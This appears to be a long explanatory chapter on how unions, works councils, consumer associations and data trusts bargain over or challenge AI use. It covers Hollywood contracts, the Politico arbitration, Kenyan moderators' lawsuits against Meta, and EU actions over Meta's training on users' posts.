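The writers' contract stopped studios from using AI to reduce a writer's fee or credit. Without it, a studio might have generated a screenplay with AI and paid a writer the lower rewrite fee to revise it. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the contract treats this writer as the first author of the script. Studios must also tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated, and cannot require writers to use AI software. Writers may choose to use it if the studio agrees.

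The actors won consent and payment rules for digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a real performer's voice or likeness. For performers generated entirely by AI, the studios agreed only to notify the union and bargain.

Neither contract settled whether developers could train models on films and scripts. The WGA reserved the right to argue that its contract or other law prohibits this. But studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so most screenwriters cannot license their scripts to a developer or sue one for copying them. In December 2024 the WGA wrote to the heads of seven studios asking them to stop what it called the theft of writers' work.

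### The writers' contract of 2026

The writers approved their next contract by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the WGA (2026). It runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030 and keeps the 2023 rules. It also requires studios to notify the guild in writing if they license members' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the studio doesn't have to pay them.

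The union put more effort into health insurance. The WGA expects the contract to add at least $321 million in contributions to its health fund. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* suggests that the writers gave up stronger AI rules for this money. This is plausible because the guild called the fund a key focus of the talks, but the contract doesn't show which AI rules the studios would otherwise have accepted.

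### The actors' contract and synthetic performers

SAG-AFTRA's contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Its most important AI rule concerns "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look like human performers but are not recognisable as any real actor and do not have a human voice. Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress who attracted wide attention in 2025, made the issue urgent for the union.

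According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers say they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or programme compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. If a producer argues that a stunt is too dangerous for a human, the union can therefore answer that a replica of a paid actor could perform it.

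A producer that wants to use a synthetic performer must notify the union and bargain with it on a fixed schedule. If they can't agree, the union can take the case to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed what a human actor would have earned.

The union had been expected to ask for a simpler rule, the so-called Tilly Tax, under which a producer using a synthetic performer would have paid the union's fund whatever a human actor would have earned in the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused because they considered the use of synthetic performers still hypothetical.

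Suppose an actor costs $10,000 and a synthetic performer costs $2,000, saving the producer $8,000. The Tilly Tax would add $10,000 to the synthetic performer's cost, making the actor cheaper. Under arbitration, if the union had a 50 percent chance of winning $10,000, the producer would expect to pay $5,000 and would still save $3,000. Damages would have to exceed $16,000 to make the actor cheaper. Whether the rule deters producers could therefore depend on the union's right to seek more than the actor's pay.

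Delay adds to the producer's costs. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that bargaining and arbitration would take about a month, which could disrupt a shooting schedule. He also argued that companies will avoid synthetics because they cannot predict what an arbitrator will decide.

Critics within the union think the same vagueness will help the studios. The contract does not define "significant additional value", and RedShark News reports that these critics fear producers will test the term's limits. The first arbitration will probably show which side is right. If the producer wins, others could see synthetics as much less risky, whereas a large damages award would strengthen the union's position.

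The contract also changed several rules on replicas:

| Issue | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica that a producer makes from film footage, without scanning the actor | The rules did not mention this method explicitly | The same consent and payment rules apply as for a scan |
| Replica that the producer did not create | The actor must consent, but the two sides negotiate the fee freely | The fee must be at least the daily minimum, and the actor can earn residuals (payments for reuse) |
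| Replica used to dub a performance into another language | The producer does not need consent | The producer needs consent for films that start shooting from 1 July 2027 |

Studios must notify SAG-AFTRA if they license performances for AI training, much as they must notify the WGA. The SAG-AFTRA requirement applies only if an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and uses the performances to train a commercial system for the public. The clause does not require studios to tell the union when they train models for their own use.

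### Labour peace until 2030

RedShark News reports that the studios' top priority in 2026 was a longer period without strikes. The unions gave them four years instead of the usual three, so SAG-AFTRA cannot strike over AI until mid-2030. If synthetics become much cheaper or more convincing in 2027, the union can bargain and arbitrate over individual productions, but it cannot strike for a stricter rule. Critics consider four years too long when AI is changing so quickly.

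AI could also weaken the next strike, because studios might keep filming with replicas of the striking actors. The 2026 contract prohibits this where a replica requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. The prohibition may be hard to enforce because strikes usually begin after a contract has ended, and SAG-AFTRA told its members in 2023 that it could not arbitrate claims that arose after the previous contract ended.

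SAG-AFTRA members ratified the 2026 contract with 91.42 percent of ballots in favour, but only 19.25 percent of eligible members voted, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. About 17.6 percent of eligible members therefore voted for the contract. In 2023, SAG-AFTRA reported 78.33 percent in favour on a turnout of 38.15 percent, or about 29.9 percent of eligible members.

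The lower turnout doesn't necessarily mean members disliked the deal. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* describes calm negotiations and a result almost everyone expected, so many members may have seen little point in voting. But the union's leaders can't use the 91 percent as evidence that most actors support the AI rules.

### How journalists enforced an AI clause at Politico

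Politico's union contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice before it introduces new AI technology that will substantially affect union members' jobs. If the union asks, the company must bargain over the effects. Politico can then implement its final proposal even if the union still objects. AI that assists newsgathering must also comply with the company's ethical standards and have human oversight.

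In August 2024 the union filed grievances over two products. One published live summaries of the Democratic National Convention and, later, the vice-presidential debate. The other, Capitol AI Report-Builder, let subscribers generate policy reports of about 500 words from Politico's journalism.

An arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) says he found that Politico had not given the union notice or a chance to bargain. The live summaries appeared prominently on Politico's homepage without human editing, and the company left factual errors uncorrected. The report builder also made glaring errors, and no editor checked its reports. The arbitrator concluded that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

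This account comes from the winning side, but Politico's managers didn't contest the result. They say they respect the decision but insist that the company must adapt quickly to AI (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*).

The two sides then negotiated a remedy. NewsGuild's *VICTORY* announced in 2026 that Politico had agreed to shut down the report builder and not to revive the live summaries. The notice rule alone could not have achieved this, because Politico could have given notice, bargained for 60 days, and then launched both products over the union's objections. But the human oversight rule continues to apply after a launch.

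The case took 15 months to reach a ruling, long after the convention and the debate had ended. Politico's promise not to lay off established employees because of AI also lasted only for the contract's first 15 months, which ended in April 2025. Since then, it has had to try to make any AI-related cuts through attrition. Anyone it lays off because of new AI technology gets ten extra weeks of severance pay.

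The result benefited readers as well as the roughly 225 journalists in the unit. But few newsrooms could repeat it, because only about one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022. Columbia Journalism Review, which reports this Pew Research Center figure, adds that a further 41 percent said they would join if they could.

### Organising data workers in Kenya

Some workers, unlike actors and journalists, help to build the models. Data labellers describe images or mark harmful passages so that a model can learn from them. Raters compare a chatbot's answers, and developers use their choices to improve the chatbot. Content moderators remove violent or abusive posts, and developers can use their decisions to train automatic filters.

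AI developers often use contractors to hire the people who train their models, which limits what a union can win. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay the contractor Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. The Kenyan labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. A union that bargained only with Sama could have claimed a larger share of the $12.50, but raising the total would have required OpenAI's agreement.

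Sama also moderated Facebook posts for Meta in Nairobi. It dismissed one of its moderators, Daniel Motaung, soon after he tried to form a union. Sama said he had bullied and coerced colleagues, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Motaung sued Sama and Meta in 2022.

Sama stopped moderating for Meta in 2023, and a larger group of moderators sued. They say they lost their jobs for trying to organise, and that Meta's next contractor, Majorel, refused to hire them. In May 2023 more than 150 moderators voted to form a union, but without a recognised employer it could not make Meta negotiate.

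The courts have been more useful, though slow. In June 2023 a judge called Facebook the moderators' "true employer", according to the campaign group Foxglove (2023). Settlement talks with Meta collapsed that October. Reuters' *Kenya court finds Meta can be sued over moderator layoffs* (2024) reports that the Court of Appeal then upheld the moderators' right to sue Meta in Kenya over dismissals by its contractor.

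By April 2026 the case had 187 petitioners and had not reached a full hearing. That month a judge ordered a Meta executive and several others to answer questions about their written evidence (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). The court has not yet ruled on the moderators' allegations, which include forced labour and unlawful dismissal. Another 30 former moderators have sued for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

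Sama relied on data labelling after it gave up moderation, including work for Meta's smart glasses. In February 2026 some of its workers told Swedish newspapers that they had to watch intimate footage from the glasses. Less than two months later Meta ended the contract. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026) reports that Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy. The timing may discourage other workers from speaking out, though it doesn't prove that Meta was punishing these workers for it.

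Kenyan law may become more helpful to content moderators. Omelo and Nyarianya's *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* reports that a court has upheld outsourced workers' right to join unions and benefit from workplace collective agreements. The ruling won't help moderators until they have an agreement that covers their work. In November 2026, Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* reported that the human rights group The Oversight Lab was calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

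### Organising contractors in the United States

American contractors have had similar difficulties with Google. Raters employed by the company Appen campaigned with the Alphabet Workers Union. The union had no recognised bargaining unit and could not require Google or Appen to negotiate. Public pressure helped raise the raters' pay to at least $14 an hour in January 2023. A year later, Google decided to end its contract with Appen.

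In April 2023 contractors in Texas who worked on YouTube Music voted 41 to 0 to unionise. Their direct employer was the outsourcing company Cognizant, but the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that supervises union elections, decided that Google was a joint employer because it also controlled their working conditions. Google refused to bargain while it challenged the decision. The workers lost their jobs in February 2024 when Cognizant's contract ended, before they had negotiated an agreement.

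In 2025 the contractor GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 people who evaluated Google's AI products. Some of them had been organising for better pay and job security. Internal documents reported by *Wired* indicated that GlobalLogic was using human raters to train a system that could rate answers automatically.

### Why the work is easy to move

When an AI developer outsources work, the workers can legally bargain with the contractor, but the developer controls the budget. If the contractor agrees to higher wages, the developer can refuse to pay more for the service or choose another contractor. A joint-employer ruling can require the developer to bargain too, but the Texas workers lost their jobs before their ruling had any effect.

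The developer's outside option is also unusually good. Labelling needs little more than a computer and an internet connection, so developers can move it between countries much more easily than a carmaker can move a factory. If a developer can replace a contractor's staff at an extra cost of $1 million, a strike can't cost it much more than that. A union that covers one office in Nairobi leaves most of the supply available elsewhere, as does the pool that includes only a tenth of creators.

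Moving the work can also break up a group of workers who are organising. Some of the moderators in Nairobi came from other African countries. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cites a report by NTV Kenya that dismissal would force them to leave Kenya and make their case harder to pursue.

Automation further strengthens the developer's position, particularly for simple tasks, because models can now do much of the labelling and rating that once required people. Doctors, lawyers and mathematicians who check a model's specialised answers are harder to replace, so they should have more leverage. But many work as freelancers, don't know one another and have other sources of income, which makes them hard to organise.

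### Works councils and the right to information

European employees can sometimes influence workplace AI through a works council, without a union contract or a strike. A works council represents all employees in a company, and its mandate comes from statute. Marciniak links works councils to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects consultation and collective bargaining, and argues that the introduction of AI can be negotiated rather than decided by managers alone.

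European works councils deal with decisions that affect employees in more than one country. Employees can request one if their company has at least 1,000 employees in the countries covered by the rules, including at least 150 in each of two countries. Management must inform and consult the council about matters such as a plan to automate customer service across Europe. The council can give an opinion but cannot veto the plan.

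Works councils in some countries have stronger powers. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement, or a decision by a conciliation board, before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The council can also bring in an expert to assess an AI system at the employer's expense. But in January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to let a council block the use of ChatGPT at a manufacturer, because employees used the chatbot through private accounts that the company couldn't monitor.

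Spain's 2021 riders' law, best known for treating food delivery couriers as employees, also requires every company with a works council to explain to the council the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions, hiring or dismissal. A council could learn, for instance, that a scheduling system gives fewer shifts to people who reject late requests, and a union could then bargain over that rule. The law does not entitle the council to see the source code or let it reject the system.

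The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, gives workers similar rights at companies that organise work through apps and websites. These platforms must tell workers and their representatives how automated systems monitor them, allocate tasks and set pay. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand an explanation. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part.

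These rights are less useful if the employer cannot inspect the system it has bought, a problem Marciniak raised. A council could ask the employer to include a disclosure requirement in its contract with the developer, which would give employees some indirect influence over the developer's terms.

The directive could also help some people who train AI models, because it covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides. A labeller in Madrid who gets tasks through a platform can use it to find out how the platform's software assigns work and rates her. The directive applies only to work performed in the EU, so it does not cover a labeller doing the same tasks in Nairobi.

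## Consumer associations and representative actions

Like works councils, consumer associations in the European Union get their mandate from statute, but the people they represent don't elect them and may never have heard of them. In May 2025 Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association in western Germany, asked a court to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of Facebook and Instagram users. It didn't need the users' permission or evidence that the training had caused them any loss.

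### What the EU directive allows

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), usually known as the Representative Actions Directive, requires every member state to let qualified entities sue companies that harm consumers by breaking any of a long list of EU laws. Qualified entities are approved bodies, mainly consumer associations, but public authorities can qualify too.

An association that wants to sue in another member state must be a solvent non-profit with at least 12 months of public work for consumers. It must disclose its funding sources and be independent of businesses with a financial interest in the lawsuit. Its home government must check at least every five years that it still meets these conditions. Countries can set their own criteria for domestic cases, and may approve a body for a single lawsuit.

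A qualified entity can ask for an injunction ordering the company to stop a practice or not to start it. It doesn't have to show that anyone lost money or that the company acted deliberately or carelessly. Every user benefits from the order, so the association avoids the recruitment problem that Olson described.

It can also ask for redress, such as compensation, a refund or a lower price. Redress uses up each consumer's own claim, because someone the association represents can't sue the same company again over the same matter. Consumers must therefore have a chance to say whether they want to take part, and countries handle this differently:

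| Rule for residents | Examples |
|---|---|
| Opt-in | Germany, France, Italy, Austria, Sweden, Ireland |
| Opt-out | Netherlands, Portugal |
| The court can choose | Belgium, Denmark |

People who live outside the country where an action is brought always have to opt in. A Dutch action against a chatbot company could cover every affected user in the Netherlands automatically, but a user in Belgium would have to opt in. Germany makes opting in easier by letting consumers register until three weeks after the final hearing, when they have a better idea of who will win.

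The Directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, and EU consumer law has no equivalent of the $150,000 per book that Anthropic risked in the American authors' case, so an association's threat to seek money is much weaker. But an injunction case can help consumers get compensation later. The time limit on their own claims stops running while the case is pending, and a final ruling against the company counts as evidence in subsequent claims in any member state.

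### Why associations bring so few cases

The lawsuit in the earlier example would cost $2 million and seek the $30 owed to each of a million people. If the chance of winning is 60 percent, an American law firm that takes a quarter of the $30 million can expect $4.5 million on average, so the case is a good investment.

A European association that brought the same case with its own money would normally receive none of the compensation. In redress actions the loser pays the winner's costs, so if the association won, it would get back at most the €2 million it spent. If it lost, it would also have to pay the company's costs, say another €2 million. Its expected loss would be 40 percent of €4 million, or €1.6 million, while the consumers could expect to gain €18 million. The number of cases an association brings therefore depends more on its budget than on how many good claims it finds.

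The Directive tries to reduce this problem. Member states must ensure that costs don't prevent associations from suing, for example by subsidising associations or lowering court fees, and may let them charge participants a modest entry fee. Consumers have to pay the company's costs only if their own misconduct caused them.

Outside investors can pay for redress actions where national law allows it, but they may not steer a case against consumers' interests or fund a case against a competitor. Google, for example, could not finance a claim over Meta's AI training. heise online's *German-Austrian attack on Meta's business model* reports that an investor will receive 9.5 percent of any compensation in a German case about Meta's tracking of users. The Austrian association that brought the case wants €5,000 for each adult. Such funding restores some of the incentive that American lawyers have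 to bring cases, but investors have little reason to fund an injunction, which produces no money to share.

Associations face obstacles besides money. Euroconsumers' *Re-act project* (2026), an EU-funded pilot to help them bring digital cases, also mentions the difficulty of putting a figure on online harm and of managing large numbers of claimants over many years.

No official count of actions under the Directive exists yet, because member states don't have to send their first figures to the European Commission until June 2027. The law firm CMS's *European Class Action Report 2025* (2025) counted 97 class actions in Europe in 2024, down from 135 the year before, but that total includes cases outside the Directive.

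Governments have also been slow to adopt the laws the Directive requires. The deadline was December 2022, but Bulgaria met the requirement only in February 2026 and Spain still hadn't by September. BEUC's *From collective harm to redress* (2026) reports that the Spanish parliament had postponed its deadline for amendments 53 times. BEUC is the federation of European consumer associations and campaigned for the Directive. Even where the law allows collective actions, associations may seldom bring them. Bulgaria has had collective actions since 2006, but according to BEUC, associations rarely used them because the procedures were long and complicated.

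### What associations can enforce under the AI Act

Article 110 of the EU's AI Act adds the Act to the Directive's list (European Commission, *Article 110*). This change took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). The change matters most in countries such as Luxembourg, where BEUC reports that associations can bring collective actions only under the listed laws.

By then the EU had passed the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that postponed the duties that would probably have helped consumers most. The rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that rank job applicants or assess borrowers, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028 (Osborne Clarke, 2026). Until December 2027, an association can't use these rules to make a bank check its credit-scoring system for bias, though it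 may be able to sue under data protection law.

Several other parts of the Act already apply:

- AI systems may not manipulate people, or exploit their age or disability, in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm.
- Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned apps that create sexual images of real people without their consent.
- Chatbots must make it clear that they are not human, unless this is obvious.
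- Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

An association might use the ban on manipulation against a companion app that makes lonely teenagers feel guilty for logging off. The Directive wouldn't require the association to identify a particular teenager who had been harmed. But the ban covers only manipulation that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so the association would need good evidence about the app's effects.

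The duty to have a copyright policy is less useful to associations. The Directive covers a law only to the extent that it protects consumers, and it excludes people harmed in their trade or profession, such as novelists. Taylor Wessing (2026) raises the possibility of a mass claim by ordinary users whose pictures, texts and videos were used for training. But the main EU copyright laws aren't on the Directive's list, so these users would need another procedure.

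Compensation will also be difficult to get under the AI Act. The Directive lets associations claim it only where another law gives consumers a right to it, and the Act doesn't. Associations will probably use the Act mainly to seek injunctions.

### The attempt to stop Meta in Cologne

Meta announced on 14 April 2025 that from 27 May it would train AI on adult users' public posts, comments and photos. It would also use their conversations with its AI. Users could object by filling in a form. Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April, and on 12 May it asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for a provisional ban. The request covered only what users had posted publicly, not their conversations with the AI.

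The association argued that Meta would break two EU laws. The Digital Markets Act prohibits the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without users' consent, and Meta planned to put Facebook and Instagram posts into one dataset. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data. Meta relied on its "legitimate interest" instead of asking for consent. A company can use this basis only if it has a genuine interest and needs the data to pursue it, and if the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own.

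The court held a hearing on 22 May and refused the ban the next day. In its judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the court interpreted "combining" narrowly. Meta would break the Digital Markets Act only if it deliberately linked one person's Facebook data to the same person's Instagram data, for instance to build a profile. Under this interpretation, mixing partly de-identified fragments from millions of people did not count as combining.

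The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest under the GDPR in offering an assistant adapted to regional customs, and thought it had no equally good substitute for the data. The posts were already visible to anyone, and users had about six weeks to object or make their posts private. The judges admitted that people who posted before June 2024 had no reason to expect this use, and that someone who appears in another person's photo can't object to it. They still considered the likely harm small because Meta had agreed to safeguards such as removing some identifying details.

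The ruling is least persuasive on sensitive data. The GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing information about people's health, religion or sex life, and the judges had no doubt that the posts contained some. Drawing on an EU ruling about search engines, they decided that the prohibition would apply to other people's data in a post only after those people asked Meta to remove it. But a woman who doesn't know that a friend has posted about her illness can't ask for this. And while a search engine can delete a link at any time, the judges themselves recognised that removing data from a trained model is difficult.

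Paulina Jo Pesch, a German law professor, makes broader criticisms in *AI hot mess* (2025). Her account of the hearing relies on two people who attended, one of them from the association's side. They told her that the judges initially said Meta's plan would clearly violate the Digital Markets Act and suggested that Meta wait two or three months, but Meta refused. The night before the hearing, Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises Meta in the EU, had announced in a one-page press release that the training could go ahead with safeguards. Pesch thinks the judges gave this press release too much weight. She also wonders whether they felt pressure not to obstruct European AI, but she has no direct evidence of it, and judges can legitimately change their minds after a hearing.

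The ruling was provisional. The judges had to decide quickly whether Meta's account was more likely than not to be true, and couldn't refer legal questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The ruling can't be appealed further, and PwC's *Verwendung personenbezogener Daten zum KI-Training verstößt laut OLG Köln nicht gegen DMA* (2025) explains that Verbraucherzentrale NRW could decide whether to bring a full case.

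The association did win on its right to sue. Meta had argued that the association had no standing to enforce the Digital Markets Act, but the court found no sign that enforcement by the European Commission takes precedence over private lawsuits. Associations can use this reasoning if a developer of general-purpose models makes the same objection under the AI Act, since the Commission also supervises those developers.

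### What followed the Cologne ruling

Meta started training on 27 May. A month later SOMI, a Dutch foundation, asked another German court, in Schleswig, to stop it. The court rejected the request on 12 August because SOMI had known about the plan since April and had waited too long. According to *Meta sees German injunction bid over AI training rejected in privacy case* (Tar, 2025), court documents indicated that the training probably violated EU privacy law. SOMI might therefore have won if it had filed earlier.

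Verbraucherzentrale NRW had gone to court 28 days after Meta's announcement, and SOMI after 74 days. Pesch objects that Meta's plans only became clear during the Cologne hearing, which revealed that the data would train Llama, the general-purpose model that Meta also offers to others. An association that waits for such details may be too late for an urgent order, but without them it may fail to show how serious the risk is.

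SOMI has since sought damages. MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026) reports that SOMI filed a collective action for users in Germany in February 2026. SOMI also accuses Meta of giving its AI chatbot an "addictive design" and wants better safeguards for minors and adults. Two months later, it sued Meta in Denmark over the effects of Facebook and Instagram on minors' mental health, not over AI. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists the Danish case as ongoing.

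The Austrian privacy group noyb, a qualified entity, threatened Meta with similar action in a formal demand on 14 May 2025 and gave it a week to respond. The Star's *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data* (2025) reports that noyb's founder, Max Schrems, said more than 400 million European users could each demand around €500, which would come to €200 billion. But noyb took no part in the Cologne case, and its *Meta AI* (2025) confirms that it had not brought its own case when the court ruled.

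The €200 billion figure greatly overstates what Meta is likely to pay. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested €100 as compensation for loss of control alone over data in a Facebook leak, according to vzbv's *Following BGH ruling on Facebook data leak* (2024). Most countries also require consumers to opt in. If a court found the training unlawful, and 1 percent of Meta's users joined and received €100 each, Meta would pay €400 million, or 0.2 percent of Schrems's figure.

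### Complaints to regulators

Complaining to a regulator is much cheaper for an association than suing, and the association doesn't risk having to pay the company's legal costs. The disadvantage is that the regulator decides what happens next.

In June 2024 noyb filed one of the most effective complaints about AI, challenging Meta's earlier training plan in 11 European countries. Ireland's data protection authority asked Meta to wait, and Meta postponed the training from 26 June 2024 to 27 May 2025 and added safeguards. Noyb was not solely responsible for the delay, since Verbraucherzentrale NRW and the Irish authority had also objected. These complaints and warnings delayed Meta by 11 months, whereas the two German lawsuits didn't delay it.

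The Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) tried again in May 2025, when it wrote a letter calling Meta's legal basis "highly questionable". The council pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had already rejected legitimate interest as a basis for Meta's personalised advertising, but Meta went ahead.

Other complaints have had mixed results:

| Complaint | What happened next |
|---|---|
| In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to halt new commercial releases of OpenAI's GPT models | The FTC was investigating OpenAI by July 2023, but had not brought a case by the end of 2025 |
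| In 2023 BEUC called for investigations of ChatGPT and similar systems | European data protection authorities formed a task force on ChatGPT, mainly because Italy had temporarily blocked it |
| In January 2025 Euroconsumers complained to Italy's data protection authority about the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek | Within days the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data |
| In January 2025 three American groups complained to the FTC about the companion app Replika | The FTC had brought no case by the end of the year; Italy fined Replika's developer €5 million after an investigation of its own |
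| In March 2025 noyb complained in Norway that ChatGPT had falsely described a man as the murderer of his children | OpenAI had already added web search to ChatGPT, which stopped it from repeating the claim |
| In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and its allies complained to the FTC and state attorneys general about chatbots posing as therapists | In September the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots |

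The FTC's orders of September 2025 were part of a study and didn't accuse the companies of breaking the law. The orders also followed lawsuits by parents whose children had died by suicide and press reports about Meta's rules for its chatbots, so the complaint was probably not their main cause. For the same reason, it was probably not the main cause of the decision by Character.AI, one of the seven companies, to bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025.

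American associations depend more on regulators than European ones do. They usually can't sue on behalf of consumers in general, although the District of Columbia lets some non-profits do so. The FTC doesn't have to act on a complaint, and it normally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. In the EU, a data protection authority must deal with complaints from the people affected, who can go to court if it ignores them.

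Publicity sometimes works faster than complaints or lawsuits. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a teddy bear running on an OpenAI model, had told the group's testers where to find knives and discussed sexual fetishes with them. Within days OpenAI cut off the manufacturer, FoloToy, which suspended sales. FoloToy put the bear back on sale later that month, saying it had improved the safeguards. OpenAI lost little by dropping one toymaker, whereas Meta would have lost the use of millions of Europeans' posts by giving in to the associations.

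## Data trusts, data cooperatives and data intermediaries

Verbraucherzentrale NRW could sue over Meta's whole training plan, but it didn't hold the users' individual data rights, so each user still had to object separately. A data trust would let people hand such rights to trustees, who would exercise them collectively.

### How a data trust would work

The best-known version of the idea comes from *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), by the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. The paper starts from the fact that people give away a little data many times a day. No single disclosure seems worth a dispute, but companies can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life. The GDPR gives people rights over this data, but very few use them. In one study the paper cites, some large organisations said they had never received an access request, although the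 right had existed for more than 15 years.

Their proposal has five steps:

1. People place their data rights in a trust with written terms. One trust might support medical research, while another might try to earn as much as possible.
2. Independent trustees take charge of the rights and owe the members undivided loyalty.
3. The trustees use the right of access to find out what a company holds. They use the right to portability to move data to companies that accept the trust's terms, and the right to erasure to withdraw it from companies that don't.
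4. They negotiate terms for all members at once. Someone joining a social media site would simply name her trust instead of accepting the site's conditions.
5. A member who dislikes the results can switch to another trust.

### Why they prefer trust law

Delacroix and Lawrence reject ownership as the basis for controlling personal data. They compare the data to a river rather than a house, because what one person does with it affects others downstream. Owners would also have to monitor every use of their data, and few people have the time or knowledge to do that.

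An ordinary contract leaves each user facing a much stronger company. The law professor Jack Balkin has suggested making the companies "information fiduciaries" with a duty to their users. Delacroix and Lawrence object that a company can't be loyal to its users while it profits from their data for its shareholders. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes.

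An independent trustee avoids that conflict. She can take a fee, but she can't otherwise profit from the trust. Her duty is stricter than an ordinary duty of care, which requires only reasonable precautions. If a member complains, the trustee has to show that she acted in the members' interests, and a court can intervene if she didn't.

### Many trusts or one

Delacroix and Lawrence want many competing trusts because people disagree about how their data should be used. A patient with a rare disease may want every researcher to see her records while her neighbour wants nobody to see his, and a single national trust could not satisfy both.

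But competition between trusts would weaken their bargaining power. In the earlier example, a pool of all 10,000 creators gets 50. Ten pools of 1,000 that negotiate separately get about 2.6 each, or 26 in total, barely more than the 25 that creators get without pooling. The trusts could negotiate together, but a developer might then accuse them of price-fixing. Delacroix and Lawrence expect specialised trusts to make agreements with larger general ones, which would help if competition authorities allowed it.

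### Cooperatives, unions and mediators

Several other bodies pool data under different rules:

| Body | Who decides how others use the data | What members mainly get |
|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Trustees, under the trust's terms | Loyal management of their rights |
| Data cooperative | Members, by voting directly or electing a board | A say in decisions, and sometimes a share of profits |
| Data union | Usually the organisers, with each person choosing whether to join | Payment for data |
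| Mediator of individual data | The mediator, under rules its members accept | Royalties or wages for data |

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl proposed mediators of individual data in their 2018 essay *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*. They regard data as work that deserves pay. A mediator would bargain over its members' royalties or wages, set standards for the quality of their data, and handle their accounts. Delacroix and Lawrence put less weight on payment because they doubt that money can repair the harm done when companies misuse personal information.

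Organisations often mix these forms. A trust's terms can require the trustees to consult members, which makes it work much like a cooperative. *Data Cooperatives* (2025) argues that cooperatives also owe their members a fiduciary duty. Some cooperatives pay members, as a data union would.

### Can trustees use other people's data rights?

A 2019 legal report for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, concluded that nobody can hold data in a trust because data isn't property. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that trusts hold rights rather than things. For example, a lawyer who keeps a client's money in a bank account holds a right to be paid by the bank. On this view, trustees need only hold the rights that the GDPR creates, whoever owns the data.

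This is a good answer about trust law, but the GDPR creates a separate difficulty. Article 80 lets people authorise a non-profit to complain to a regulator or go to court for them. It doesn't mention the rights of access, erasure or portability, so Delacroix and Lawrence thought new legislation would be needed before trustees could take over those rights.

People can still ask someone to send requests for them. In 2021 an Amsterdam court rejected Uber's argument that drivers were abusing the right of access by requesting data to help their union. But the EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 states that GDPR rights are personal and that people can't waive them. Trustees in the EU would therefore act more like agents whom each member can overrule. A developer could break up a strong pool of creators by paying members individually for their consent.

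The rights are also narrower than the proposal needs. Portability covers only data that a person has provided, and only if the company relies on her consent or a contract to process it. A company can refuse erasure if it has an overriding legitimate interest in keeping the data. It has a month to answer an access request, whereas Delacroix and Lawrence imagine automated answers within milliseconds.

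Companies may not cooperate either. Worker Info Exchange, a British non-profit, tried to collect drivers' data by sending platforms many access requests. *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the platforms' failure to comply hampered the effort. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and its rival Ola to disclose more about their automated decisions, but only after years of litigation by drivers.

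### Erasure after training

The trustees could threaten to have a member's posts erased so that the developer can't use them to train its next model, but they usually couldn't force the developer to retrain its current one.

A regulator can sometimes make a company delete a trained model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission did this to the photo app Everalbum, which had trained facial recognition models on users' pictures without proper consent. Trustees could ask a regulator to seek a similar order, but the regulator would decide whether to do so.

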